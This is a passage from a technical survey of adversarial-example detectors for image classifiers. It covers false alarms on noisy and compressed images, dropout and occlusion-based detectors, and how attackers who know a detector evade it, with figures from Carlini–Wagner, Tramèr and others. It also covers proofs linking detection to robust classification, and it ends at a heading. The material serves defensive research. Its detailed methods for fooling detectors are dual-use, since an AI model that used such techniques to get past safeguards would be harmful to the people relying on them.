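If ordinary variation resembles an attack, a detector tested only on clean images will raise more false alarms in use than in testing. *When Not to Classify* (2017) accounts for this with a harder MNIST test, which adds random noise to every pixel of the clean digits, with the same mean and variance as the changes FGSM makes. It then retrains the classifier on noisy digits and repeats the attack, so that the adversarial examples fool the new classifier. A detector can no longer succeed just by picking up a speckled background. The CIFAR-10 experiments use the original photographs, on the grounds that these are already noisy.

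*Feature-Filter* (2021) reports false alarms on ImageNet photographs with three kinds of random noise added. The test used only images whose label the noise had not changed, so every flag was a false alarm. Depending on the noise and the settings, the detector flagged 19% to 26% of the images when it considered only the classifier's top label, and 5% to 10% when it considered the top five. The stricter top-label criterion would make the detector unusable for most services that receive noisy pictures.

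Flagging a noisy image is less of a problem when the noise has made the classifier wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. They recommend that researchers consider testing defences on corrupted-image benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. For a detector, such a test should count flags on correctly classified and misclassified images separately, because a system may benefit from rejecting the misclassified ones.

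*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of false alarms on compressed images. Kim, Kim and Woo worked with deepfake classifiers, which label a picture of a face as real or fake. Their adversarial examples were 1,002 computer-generated faces, with pixel values changed by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale so that the classifiers would label them real.

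Kim and colleagues' first detector crops the picture in three ways and records how much each crop changes the output of eight deepfake classifiers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, turns these 24 numbers into a score. In the first test, the detector had an AUROC of 98.1% and flagged fewer than 0.5% of unaltered fakes. Kim and colleagues then ran it on the test images of a public competition and sorted the clean ones by JPEG quality, which they had to estimate from the images.

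| Estimated JPEG quality | Clean images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Across all of these images, the false positive rate was about 27%. Even for the best-quality images, it was more than ten times the rate in the first test.

JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint blocks in the picture. When Kim and colleagues compressed real photographs, the eight classifiers responded to the crops almost as they did for adversarial images. Noise, blur and rotation produced less similar responses. The attack may partly explain why compressed photographs resembled adversarial images, because it simulated JPEG compression at every step so that its changes would survive compression.

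Training on compressed images may help. In a smaller test, a random forest distinguished 400 adversarial images from 400 compressed real ones with an AUROC of 95.2%.

Kim and colleagues also tried detecting adversarial faces by their Mahalanobis distance from the class averages, but compressed real faces usually lay farther away than adversarial ones. The AUROC for separating the two was between 1% and 18%, so the detector ranked the compressed face as more suspicious in 82% to 99% of pairs.

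A detector that combined the distances at five layers had an AUROC of 100% on 100 images of each kind. But on the full set of 24,404 competition images, it caught none of the 1,002 adversarial ones. Part of the reason is that Kim and colleagues recomputed the averages and covariances on the larger, more varied data without retraining the decision rule. The new statistics made the average distance almost seven times as large, so the rule learned on the small sample no longer fitted. Five attempts to repair the detector, including rescaling the features, still caught at most 4.4% of the adversarial images.

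Compression can also hide an attack. Another of their methods smooths the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and measures how much a deepfake classifier's output changes. With the best of six classifiers, the AUROC was 81% to 98% on uncompressed images, depending on the type of fake, and 58% to 79% after JPEG compression at quality 80. At quality 70, the method did no better than guessing on face swaps. A service that accepts compressed uploads may therefore get more false alarms and miss more attacks.

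### Detectors that test the classifier's stability

The one detector in the re-test that did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Feinman and colleagues proposed running the classifier on the same image many times, with different units off each time. If the output probabilities vary a lot, the detector flags the image. With *L* runs and output probabilities $F_r(x)$ in run *r*, the score is

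$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2$$

This score is the variance of each label's probability across the runs, summed over all labels. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02. If 29 runs give one label a probability of 1 and the remaining run gives another label a probability of 1, the score is 0.064, which is enough to flag the input.

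On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images at a false positive rate below 1%. When the attacker did not know about the detector, it caught 75% of Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The re-test gives no false positive rate for the CIFAR-10 result, so it is hard to judge how useful the detector would be there.

The small distortion on CIFAR-10 probably helps this detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just after crossing the boundary between two labels, and switching off a few units moves the boundary slightly. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, fooling a second network took about four times as much distortion as fooling the first on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 times as much on MNIST (5.1 compared with 2.05). The CIFAR-10 examples therefore seem to depend more on the exact network, and dropout changes the network on every run.

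*Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that tests how stable the classifier's output is when part of the image is covered. The detector slides a small dark square across the image and computes the entropy of the classifier's probabilities at each position. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The detector flags the image if the average entropy is too high.

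On CIFAR-10, with a 3 by 3 square and a 96% accurate classifier, the results depended strongly on the attack. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 4% | 96.5% |
| FGSM | 98% | 30% | 84.0% |
| PGD | 70% | 28% | 71.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 56% | 35% | 60.5% |

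The false positive rate varies because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack separately. A defender who does not know which attack to expect could not do this. As with Yadav and colleagues' noise-based detector, PGD images were harder to detect than those from an attack that stops close to the boundary, such as DeepFool, for which the accuracy was 91.5%.

Li and colleagues also repeated the test with a classifier that was only 80.8% accurate. With a 7 by 7 square, the detector's average accuracy over ten attacks fell from 81% to 65%. They explain that a weaker classifier is less certain about clean images too, so clean and adversarial images get similar entropies.

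Detection may also be easier on MNIST because ordinary classifiers label more than 99% of its digits correctly. Aldahdooh and colleagues' classifier for Tiny-ImageNet had an accuracy of only 65%. They suspect that dropout failed against some attacks on that dataset because the classifier was less uncertain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones. The good result for dropout on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to harder datasets.

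### Larger photographs

Some detectors do well on ImageNet, even though its photographs are more varied than those in CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues compiled results reported by the developers of many detectors. Natural scene statistics and NIC both averaged detection rates of at least 90% on MNIST and ImageNet, but only 80% to 89% on CIFAR-10. Another detector, which erases and refills some of the pixels and then examines the classifier's confidence, reached at least 90% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues warn that these figures come from different classifiers and attacks, so they cannot be used to conclude that ImageNet is easier.

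Image size could help or hurt, depending on how the attacker limits the distortion. Suppose a detector averages the squares of *n* whitened values, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 in clean images. The average then varies between clean images with a standard deviation of √(2/*n*). If an attack adds an independent change of typical size δ to each value, it raises the average by δ², so the signal relative to the ordinary variation is

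$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2/n}}=\delta^2\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}=\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

where *d* = δ√*n* is the L2 length of the change. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker changes each value by the same amount as before, the signal is seven times as strong. If the attacker keeps the same L2 length, it is seven times as weak.

Real pixels are not independent, so the actual factors will be smaller. The calculation still suggests that good results on ImageNet against attacks that change every pixel by a fixed amount may not extend to attacks that look for the shortest change. The calculation applies only to detectors that combine many small differences, not to LID. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that LID was ineffective on Tiny-ImageNet and blamed the large number of dimensions.

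### Simulated and real particle collisions

Another way to test a detector is to train it on one source of data and run it on another. Particle physicists routinely train classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adversarial detector trained on simulated data still works on real data.

The classifier uses 87 measurements to distinguish jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from those produced by W bosons. The attack changes simulated events so that the classifier mislabels them, but it barely changes the distribution of each measurement over the whole dataset or the correlations between measurements. Physicists' usual checks would therefore miss it. The detector is a neural network trained on clean and altered simulated events.

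Bechtle and colleagues then gave the detector real events recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Even at strict thresholds, it accepted about 80% of the real events as clean, almost the same share as for simulated ones. When they retrained the detector from different random starts, the results varied more for real events than for simulated ones. So moving from simulated to real data did not noticeably raise the average false positive rate, unlike moving to compressed faces. But a false positive rate of about 20% is already high, and they tested no altered real events, so they did not measure the true positive rate on real data.

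Bechtle and colleagues also trained the detector ten times on simulated events and counted how often it flagged each clean event. More events received two, three or four flags than would be expected if every clean event were equally likely to be flagged. They conclude that some clean events systematically resemble adversarial ones, but some events may be harder to classify than others, which would produce the same excess.

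Detection worked better on the more complex data in these experiments. On a dataset with 30 measurements per event, adversarial examples made on other networks of the same design fooled an undefended classifier about 70% of the time, and a detector reduced this to between 5% and 8%. On an artificial dataset with only two measurements per event, a detector caught 57% of adversarial events and wrongly flagged 21% of clean ones. Bechtle and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small number of measurements.

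## Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the attacks described so far target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Fooling both often requires only a slightly larger change to the image than fooling the classifier alone.

### Why a second model adds little

A detector that catches 99% of the adversarial images made by an attacker who doesn't know about it may still accept many other images that fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for those images with the usual gradient-based methods, because the detector is also a trained model with gradients.

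A ten-class classifier with a separate detector is in effect one classifier with eleven classes, the last of which means "adversarial". If attackers can make an ordinary classifier choose a particular wrong label, there is little reason to expect an extra class to stop them.

A simple calculation shows how much a detector can cost the attacker. Suppose that, close to some image, the scores of both models change in a straight line, and that fooling the classifier alone takes a change of L2 length *d*. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest and the direction that changes the detector's score fastest. The shortest change that fools the classifier and leaves the detector's score as it was has length

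$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, *c* is 0 and the detector does not increase the distortion the attacker needs. A cosine of 0.5 increases it by 15%, and a cosine of about 0.98 increases it fivefold. Two unrelated directions among the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So a detector makes the attack much harder only if its score responds to nearly the same changes as the classifier's. Real networks are nonlinear, so this is a rough guide at best.

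*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason why the outlier class and detector networks fail. These models learn only which group an input fits better. Suppose an altered image has a probability density of 10⁻⁹ among clean images and 10⁻¹² among the adversarial examples used in training. It resembles neither group, but a detector trained on equal numbers of both would give it a 99.9% probability of being clean.

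### Metzen and colleagues' own test

Metzen and colleagues expected that attackers might target their detector, and tested this on CIFAR-10. Their attack tries to raise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{loss}_{\text{classifier}}+\sigma\,\mathrm{loss}_{\text{detector}}$$

The attack tries to raise two losses, and σ sets the weight on each. The classifier's loss is high when it gives a wrong label, and the detector's loss is high when it classifies the image as clean. The attack targets only the classifier when σ is 0 and only the detector when σ is 1. In the second case, it can succeed trivially by leaving the image unchanged, so Metzen and colleagues counted only altered images that the classifier mislabelled. They tried eleven values of σ and changed each colour value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale.

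With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, and the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. Changing pixel values by the smallest step an image file can record was probably enough to fool both networks on most images.

They then trained a detector against this attack. The original detector had learned from a fixed set of adversarial examples. The new procedure makes them afresh throughout training:

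1. Take a small batch of clean training images.
2. Alter each image with a probability of one half, using an attack on the classifier and the current detector, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 1.
3. Update the detector on the batch, leaving the classifier frozen.
4. Repeat with the next batch, so that the attack adapts to the updated detector.

Such training can cycle without converging, because the detector may forget an old attack while learning to catch a new one. Metzen and colleagues found that the training converged without careful tuning. The resulting detector was more than 70% accurate for every value of σ.

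They expected an improvement for two reasons. Training might reduce the number of images that fool both networks, and it might leave the remaining ones so irregularly scattered that they would be hard to find by following gradients. The second effect would be much weaker protection, since a better search might still find them. The experiment can't distinguish between the two effects, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. An accuracy of 70% is also too low to be much use in practice. If the detector errs equally often on clean and adversarial images, it flags 30% of clean images.

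### What informed attackers achieved in the re-test

In their 2017 re-test, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and detector as a single network with an extra class and ran their own attack on it. The attack succeeded every time against the outlier class and Gong and colleagues' network. They also completely defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector. However, Carlini and Wagner had trained that detector on a fixed set of examples, so the result doesn't apply directly to the version trained against informed attackers.

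The table shows the average L2 distortion of successful attacks.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues' network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 1.1 |

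The outlier class and the network from Gong and colleagues raised the distortion an attacker needed by 10% to 13% on MNIST and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10. Metzen and colleagues' network raised it by 34%, but the typical change was still only about one grey level per colour value. Carlini and Wagner conclude that detectors built from neural networks were the least effective of those they tested.

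Kernel density detection forced the attacker to change images most on MNIST, where people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it was no obstacle, because it already failed against attackers who didn't know about it.

Dropout was the most effective detector on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say distortion increased by a factor of about five, although the averages in the table give 6.5. Even so, the typical change was about five grey levels, which they describe as entirely imperceptible.

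The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attack. They traced this to an objective that suited their search method poorly. They then looked for images that many copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would mislabel in the same way, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked much stronger than it is.

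Dropout makes attacks harder because attackers can't predict which units will be off, so they have to fool nearly every version of the network. This is about as hard as fooling a network whose parameters are unknown. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

Partly informed attackers did nearly as well as fully informed ones, but with more distortion. When the attacker and defender trained their networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacks on an undefended classifier succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.1. Adding an outlier class left the success rate at 98% and raised the average distortion to only 5.3.

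Carlini and Wagner tested Metzen and colleagues' detector against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector. On MNIST, 84% of the images made to evade one copy of the detector also evaded another. Aiming for higher confidence raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%. Attacks on the dropout detector also reached 98%, with a distortion of 4.23. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything.

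### Does a higher cost make a detector worthwhile?

Defenders can argue that a detector is useful if it forces attackers to make larger changes, even if they can always evade it. The increases of 10% to 34% are too small to support this argument, since the changes are invisible either way. The argument is stronger for dropout, but the defender has to run the classifier about 30 times for each image.

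More recent detectors also make attacks harder. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that combines two scores. For the first, the detector reconstructs the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. This score is high if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second is high if slight transformations of the image change the classifier's output a lot relative to the change in its activations. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, it had an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack.

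They then ran an attack designed to evade detectors, from *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021). Each step targets either the classifier or the detector and is designed to avoid undoing progress against the other. In the 2021 paper, the attack reduced the accuracy of four leading defences to 0% without the detectors flagging any of the images.

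The table shows how often the attack failed on CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, at a false positive rate of 5%. An attack fails if the classifier still gives the right label or the detector flags the image. The column headings give the largest change to any colour value on the 0–255 scale.

| Detector | Limit of 2.55 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 75.4% | 33.7% |
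| BEYOND (2024) | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| DLA (2020) | 62.6% | 0% |
| SID (2021) | 6.9% | 0% |
| SPAM (2019) | 1.2% | 0% |
| Trapdoor (2020) | 0% | 0% |

BEYOND uses a separate network, trained without labels, to compare an image with altered copies of itself. The two newest detectors do clearly better than the older ones, especially when the attacker can make only very small changes. But changes are still hard to see at a limit of 8, where an attack aimed directly at Yun and colleagues' combined score did even better, failing on only 21% to 23% of images.

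### Does it help to hide the detector?

Metzen and colleagues point out that full knowledge of the detector is a stronger assumption than full knowledge of the classifier. A system often has to show users the classifier's answer, but it can keep the detector's output hidden.

This is only partly true, because a system that rejects flagged inputs reveals the detector's decision each time it rejects one. According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret must be easy to replace and impossible for attackers to extract by querying the system. A trained detector meets neither condition well. It takes time to retrain, and the results for partly informed attackers suggest that a new copy would have much the same weaknesses. Dropout relies on random choices made afresh for each input, which are a more acceptable secret.

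Hiding the detector protects against attackers who never take it into account. Yun and colleagues ran an attack that makes 1,000 queries to the classifier and uses no gradients. It failed on 5.5% of images without a detector and on 97.6% with one. Because this attack ignored the detector, the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adjusts to the rejections.

### Do several detectors work better than one?

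Hendrycks and Gimpel had hoped that a combination of detectors would be harder to evade. Yun and colleagues measured how much fooling one part of their system hinders an attacker in fooling another. The direction that best fools the classifier and the direction that best lowers their first score had a median cosine of −0.76, so the two goals conflict. If the formula given earlier held exactly, this conflict would raise the distortion by about 54%.

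Their two detection scores conflicted much less, with a median cosine of −0.05, so an attacker who already keeps one score low should find it only slightly harder to keep the other low too. Adding a detector helps only if evading it conflicts with the attacker's other goals, which is hard to know without testing.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, including several detectors, and broke all of them at least partly. Some defences combined many components, but often only one or two gave any real protection, and attacking those was enough. They also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less protection than adversarial training alone.

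Yun and colleagues report a much better result for such a combination. When they attached their detector to an adversarially trained classifier, the direct attack failed on about 93% of images at a limit of 8. However, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 20% increased the attack's failure rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with 17 to 25 points for the ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained classifier may have resisted most of the attacks by itself, with the detector contributing little. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried.

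### Training detectors against informed attackers

Later researchers returned to Metzen and colleagues' idea of training a detector on attacks against itself. The most discouraging test is *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019), which studied a detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. On CIFAR-10, this detector reportedly caught 99% of adversarial images from attackers unaware of it, at a false positive rate of 1%.

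Roth and colleagues suggested that an informed attacker would look for changes that still work when noise is added. The detector caught 49% to 88% of images changed this way, depending on the amount of noise, at a false positive rate of 5%. Hosseini and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose logits resembled those of typical clean images of the wrong class, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these, so it flagged them less often than clean images.

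They next trained a small neural network on the logits of these new images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% when the attacker targeted the network itself. They then repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining 25 times. At a false positive rate of 5%, the resulting detector still caught only 2.9% of images from a new informed attack. They conclude that the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples.

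This looks very different from Metzen and colleagues' 70%, but the tests differed. Hosseini and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to eight times as much. Their detector received only 20 numbers per image (ten logits without noise and ten averaged over noisy copies) and was trained on 1,000 adversarial images per round, while Metzen and colleagues' detector received whole feature maps and had 45,000 training images. The failure is strong evidence against detectors that use only the logits, but weaker evidence against the training loop.

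Joe and colleagues use the loop to train one network that both classifies and detects. Training pulls the clean images of each class towards a fixed point in the network's output space. In each round, it pulls adversarial images that fool the current system towards a separate point, while images from failed attacks keep their original labels. The system rejects any input that lies too far from the point for its class. The worst-case success rate of informed attacks was up to 45% lower on MNIST and 27% lower on CIFAR-10 than with earlier detectors.

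*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this kind of training as a game in which the attacker alters images to raise a loss and the defender adjusts the detector to lower it. Nobody can compute the attacker's best move exactly, so training relies on an approximate search. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if this search often misses adversarial examples, the trained model won't resist an attacker who uses a better search.

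The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the second network described earlier, caught more attacks when it was trained on attacks against itself, but it still missed many. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8, 54% of successful attacks evaded it with this training and 99.8% without it.

Detectors based on class probabilities, Mahalanobis distance or hidden activations accepted between 97% and 100% of the images from attacks aimed at them. Some of their AUROCs were below 2%, so those detectors almost always scored adversarial images as cleaner than clean ones. A defender could also flag images with unusually clean scores, but an attacker who knew this could aim for a score typical of clean images.

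At a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier caught 39% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, far more than the 2.9% that Hosseini and colleagues found at the same limit. Its advantage is that it is a complete classifier, trained to recover the original label of each altered image. It is therefore close to an adversarially trained classifier, and it is similarly less accurate on clean images. It labelled 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it protects.

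The verifier did about equally well against two L∞ attacks that it had not trained on. Against an unfamiliar L2 attack, at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 1.4% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 47% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of this difference. The attack's L2 limit of 3.0 is nearly twice the length of the largest change allowed in training on CIFAR-10, but only a little over half of it on STL-10, whose images are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training in general does not carry over well to other kinds of attack.

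### Standards for testing a detector

After the re-test, Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector test it with strong iterative attacks, against fully informed attackers and on datasets other than MNIST, and publish the code. They also asked for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, or preferably the whole ROC curve.

Testing against informed attackers soon became normal. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke all thirteen defences they examined, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own tests of this kind. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks but had to design each one for its target, and they conclude that this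 work cannot be automated.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence unless there is reason to think the attack was a good one. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include several checks:

- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- Allowing more distortion should raise the success rate, eventually to 100%.
- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. If it does, the attack had not finished.
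- Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't.

*GraphRectify*, described earlier, fails the first check because its detector did better against a 100-step attack than against a one-step attack. Carlini and colleagues stress that a useless defence could still pass every check on the list.

Researchers also need to state whether they are measuring the detector alone or the whole system. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 60% of images and the detector misses half of those. The detector's true positive rate on successful attacks is 50%, but the whole system withstands the attack on 70% of images. Yun and colleagues report the whole-system figure, while Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the detector's true positive rate, so their results are not directly comparable.

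Detectors often perform poorly at low false positive rates. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had an AUROC of 79% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about it, but caught only 21.5% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

*VoteAlign* (2026) compares eight detectors on ImageNet photographs, using one threshold per detector for all five attacks. The best detector caught at least 99.48% of the adversarial images from every attack and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean photographs (0.027%). At that rate, about one flag in four would be correct in the million-image service described earlier, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if 1% of clean images were flagged. But all eight detectors faced the same adversarial images, so the attacks were not tailored to each detector.

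## What can be proved about detectors

A detector that withstands every attack its developers try may still fail against a better one. A proof could establish whether it withstands all attacks within a given distortion limit. One theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification. Researchers have also proved guarantees for particular detectors, but usually with a large loss of clean accuracy or many false alarms.

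### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a robust detector can also build a robust classifier, though the classifier may be far too slow to use. A system that combines a classifier with a detector is robust on a clean image if it accepts the image and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within the distortion limit ε of that image.

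Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the input. If the system accepts it, return the system's label.
2. If the system rejects it, search for any accepted input within ε/2 and return that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

This classifier is robust up to ε/2. Let *x* be a clean image on which the system is robust, and *x̂* an altered version within ε/2 of it. If the system accepts *x̂*, the label is right by assumption. If it rejects *x̂*, the search must find something, because *x* itself is an accepted input within ε/2 of *x̂*. The search may find a different accepted input *x′*, but that input can't be far from *x*:

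$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The system correctly labels every accepted input within ε of *x*, so its label for *x′* is correct. If the system is robust on 90% of images at ε, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at ε/2.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

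The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves *x* by at most ε and the detector accepts the altered image with a wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of the altered image has that wrong label, including the point halfway back to *x*. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of *x*, where the classifier is always right, so the detector can't have accepted the altered image.

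This direction lowers accuracy on clean images, because the detector also rejects those on which the classifier is not robust. Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof needs an image halfway between two others. Such an image always exists for L2 and L∞ distortion, but not for L0. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, any image between them differs from one of them in at least two.

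### What the theorem rules out

The search in step 2 can take far too long. On CIFAR-10, if ε/2 allows each of the 3,072 colour values to change by up to 4 grey levels, there are about 10^2,931 images to check. A gradient-based search might find an accepted image quickly, but if it finds none, one may still exist. So the theorem doesn't yield a practical classifier, and it doesn't show that a fast, robust detector is impossible.

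The construction reuses the trained system and needs no further data, so it rules out a detector that needs much less training data than a robust classifier would. Some proven limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier for a task can combine high clean accuracy with robustness at ε/2, no detector can do so at ε.

Tramèr argues that researchers should be as sceptical of a surprisingly robust detector as they would be of the classifier it implies. This is a judgement about current techniques, because a slow robust classifier might in principle be much easier to build than a fast one, though Tramèr sees no sign of this. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images, which seems to require more data rather than more computation.

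The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial patches, where the attacker may change the pixels in one small region by any amount. Patch size is not a distance in the sense the theorem requires, because two small patches in different corners don't fit inside one slightly larger patch.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For most of them, Tramèr had to estimate the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 system, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% at an L2 limit of 4, which leaves at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

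The table shows some of the detectors described earlier.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

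For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though in a few cases only slightly. Either their developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or the detectors were less robust than reported. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely, and stronger attacks did break many of the detectors.

One could object that many of these developers never claimed to stop every attack. They reported how often their detectors caught particular attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. The check therefore shows that the results can't hold against all attacks, but not that the developers misreported them.

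A detector can also pass the check and still be weak. Roth and colleagues' detector passes, but Hosseini and colleagues evaded it almost every time.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Before Tramèr's paper, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, had studied a rule much like the one in the converse. Their system abstains, meaning that it gives no label, whenever an input lies within a distance γ of the classifier's decision boundary. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or that lie within *r* of the boundary. They proved that

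$$\text{clean error}=F(\gamma)\qquad\text{adversarial error}\le F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$$

Clean error is how often the system mislabels or rejects clean images. Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can alter so that the system accepts them with a wrong label. To be accepted with a wrong label, the altered image has to end up at least γ past the boundary. An attacker who can move an image by at most ε can achieve this only if the image starts within ε − γ of the boundary or is already on the wrong side.

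A larger γ therefore means more rejected clean images and fewer successful attacks. Tramèr's converse describes the case γ = ε/2, where the two limits are equal. At γ = ε, an attack can succeed only on images that the classifier already mislabels.

Nobody can compute the exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary, so Laidlaw and Feizi ran an attack on every input and had the network abstain if the attack changed the label within a distance of γ. They also trained networks with an extra class for abstaining. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

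| System | Clean images labelled correctly | Clean images rejected | Clean images mislabelled | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Boundary rule, γ = 4 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Boundary rule, γ = 8 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Extra class, light training | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| Extra class, heavy training | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

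The results for the boundary rule fit the theorem. At γ = 4 the measured adversarial error was 29.2%, below the theorem's upper limit of 37.1%, which equals the clean error.

Both methods had to reject nearly half of all clean images to bring adversarial error down to about 12%. Even these figures are not guarantees, because they were measured by running particular attacks. Against the lightly trained network, the best single attack succeeded on 30.1% of images and the six attacks together on 35.8%, so a seventh attack might well have raised the total.

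In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that for problems with two classes, robustness trades off against clean performance no matter which inputs the classifier abstains on.

### Proving detection with an extra class

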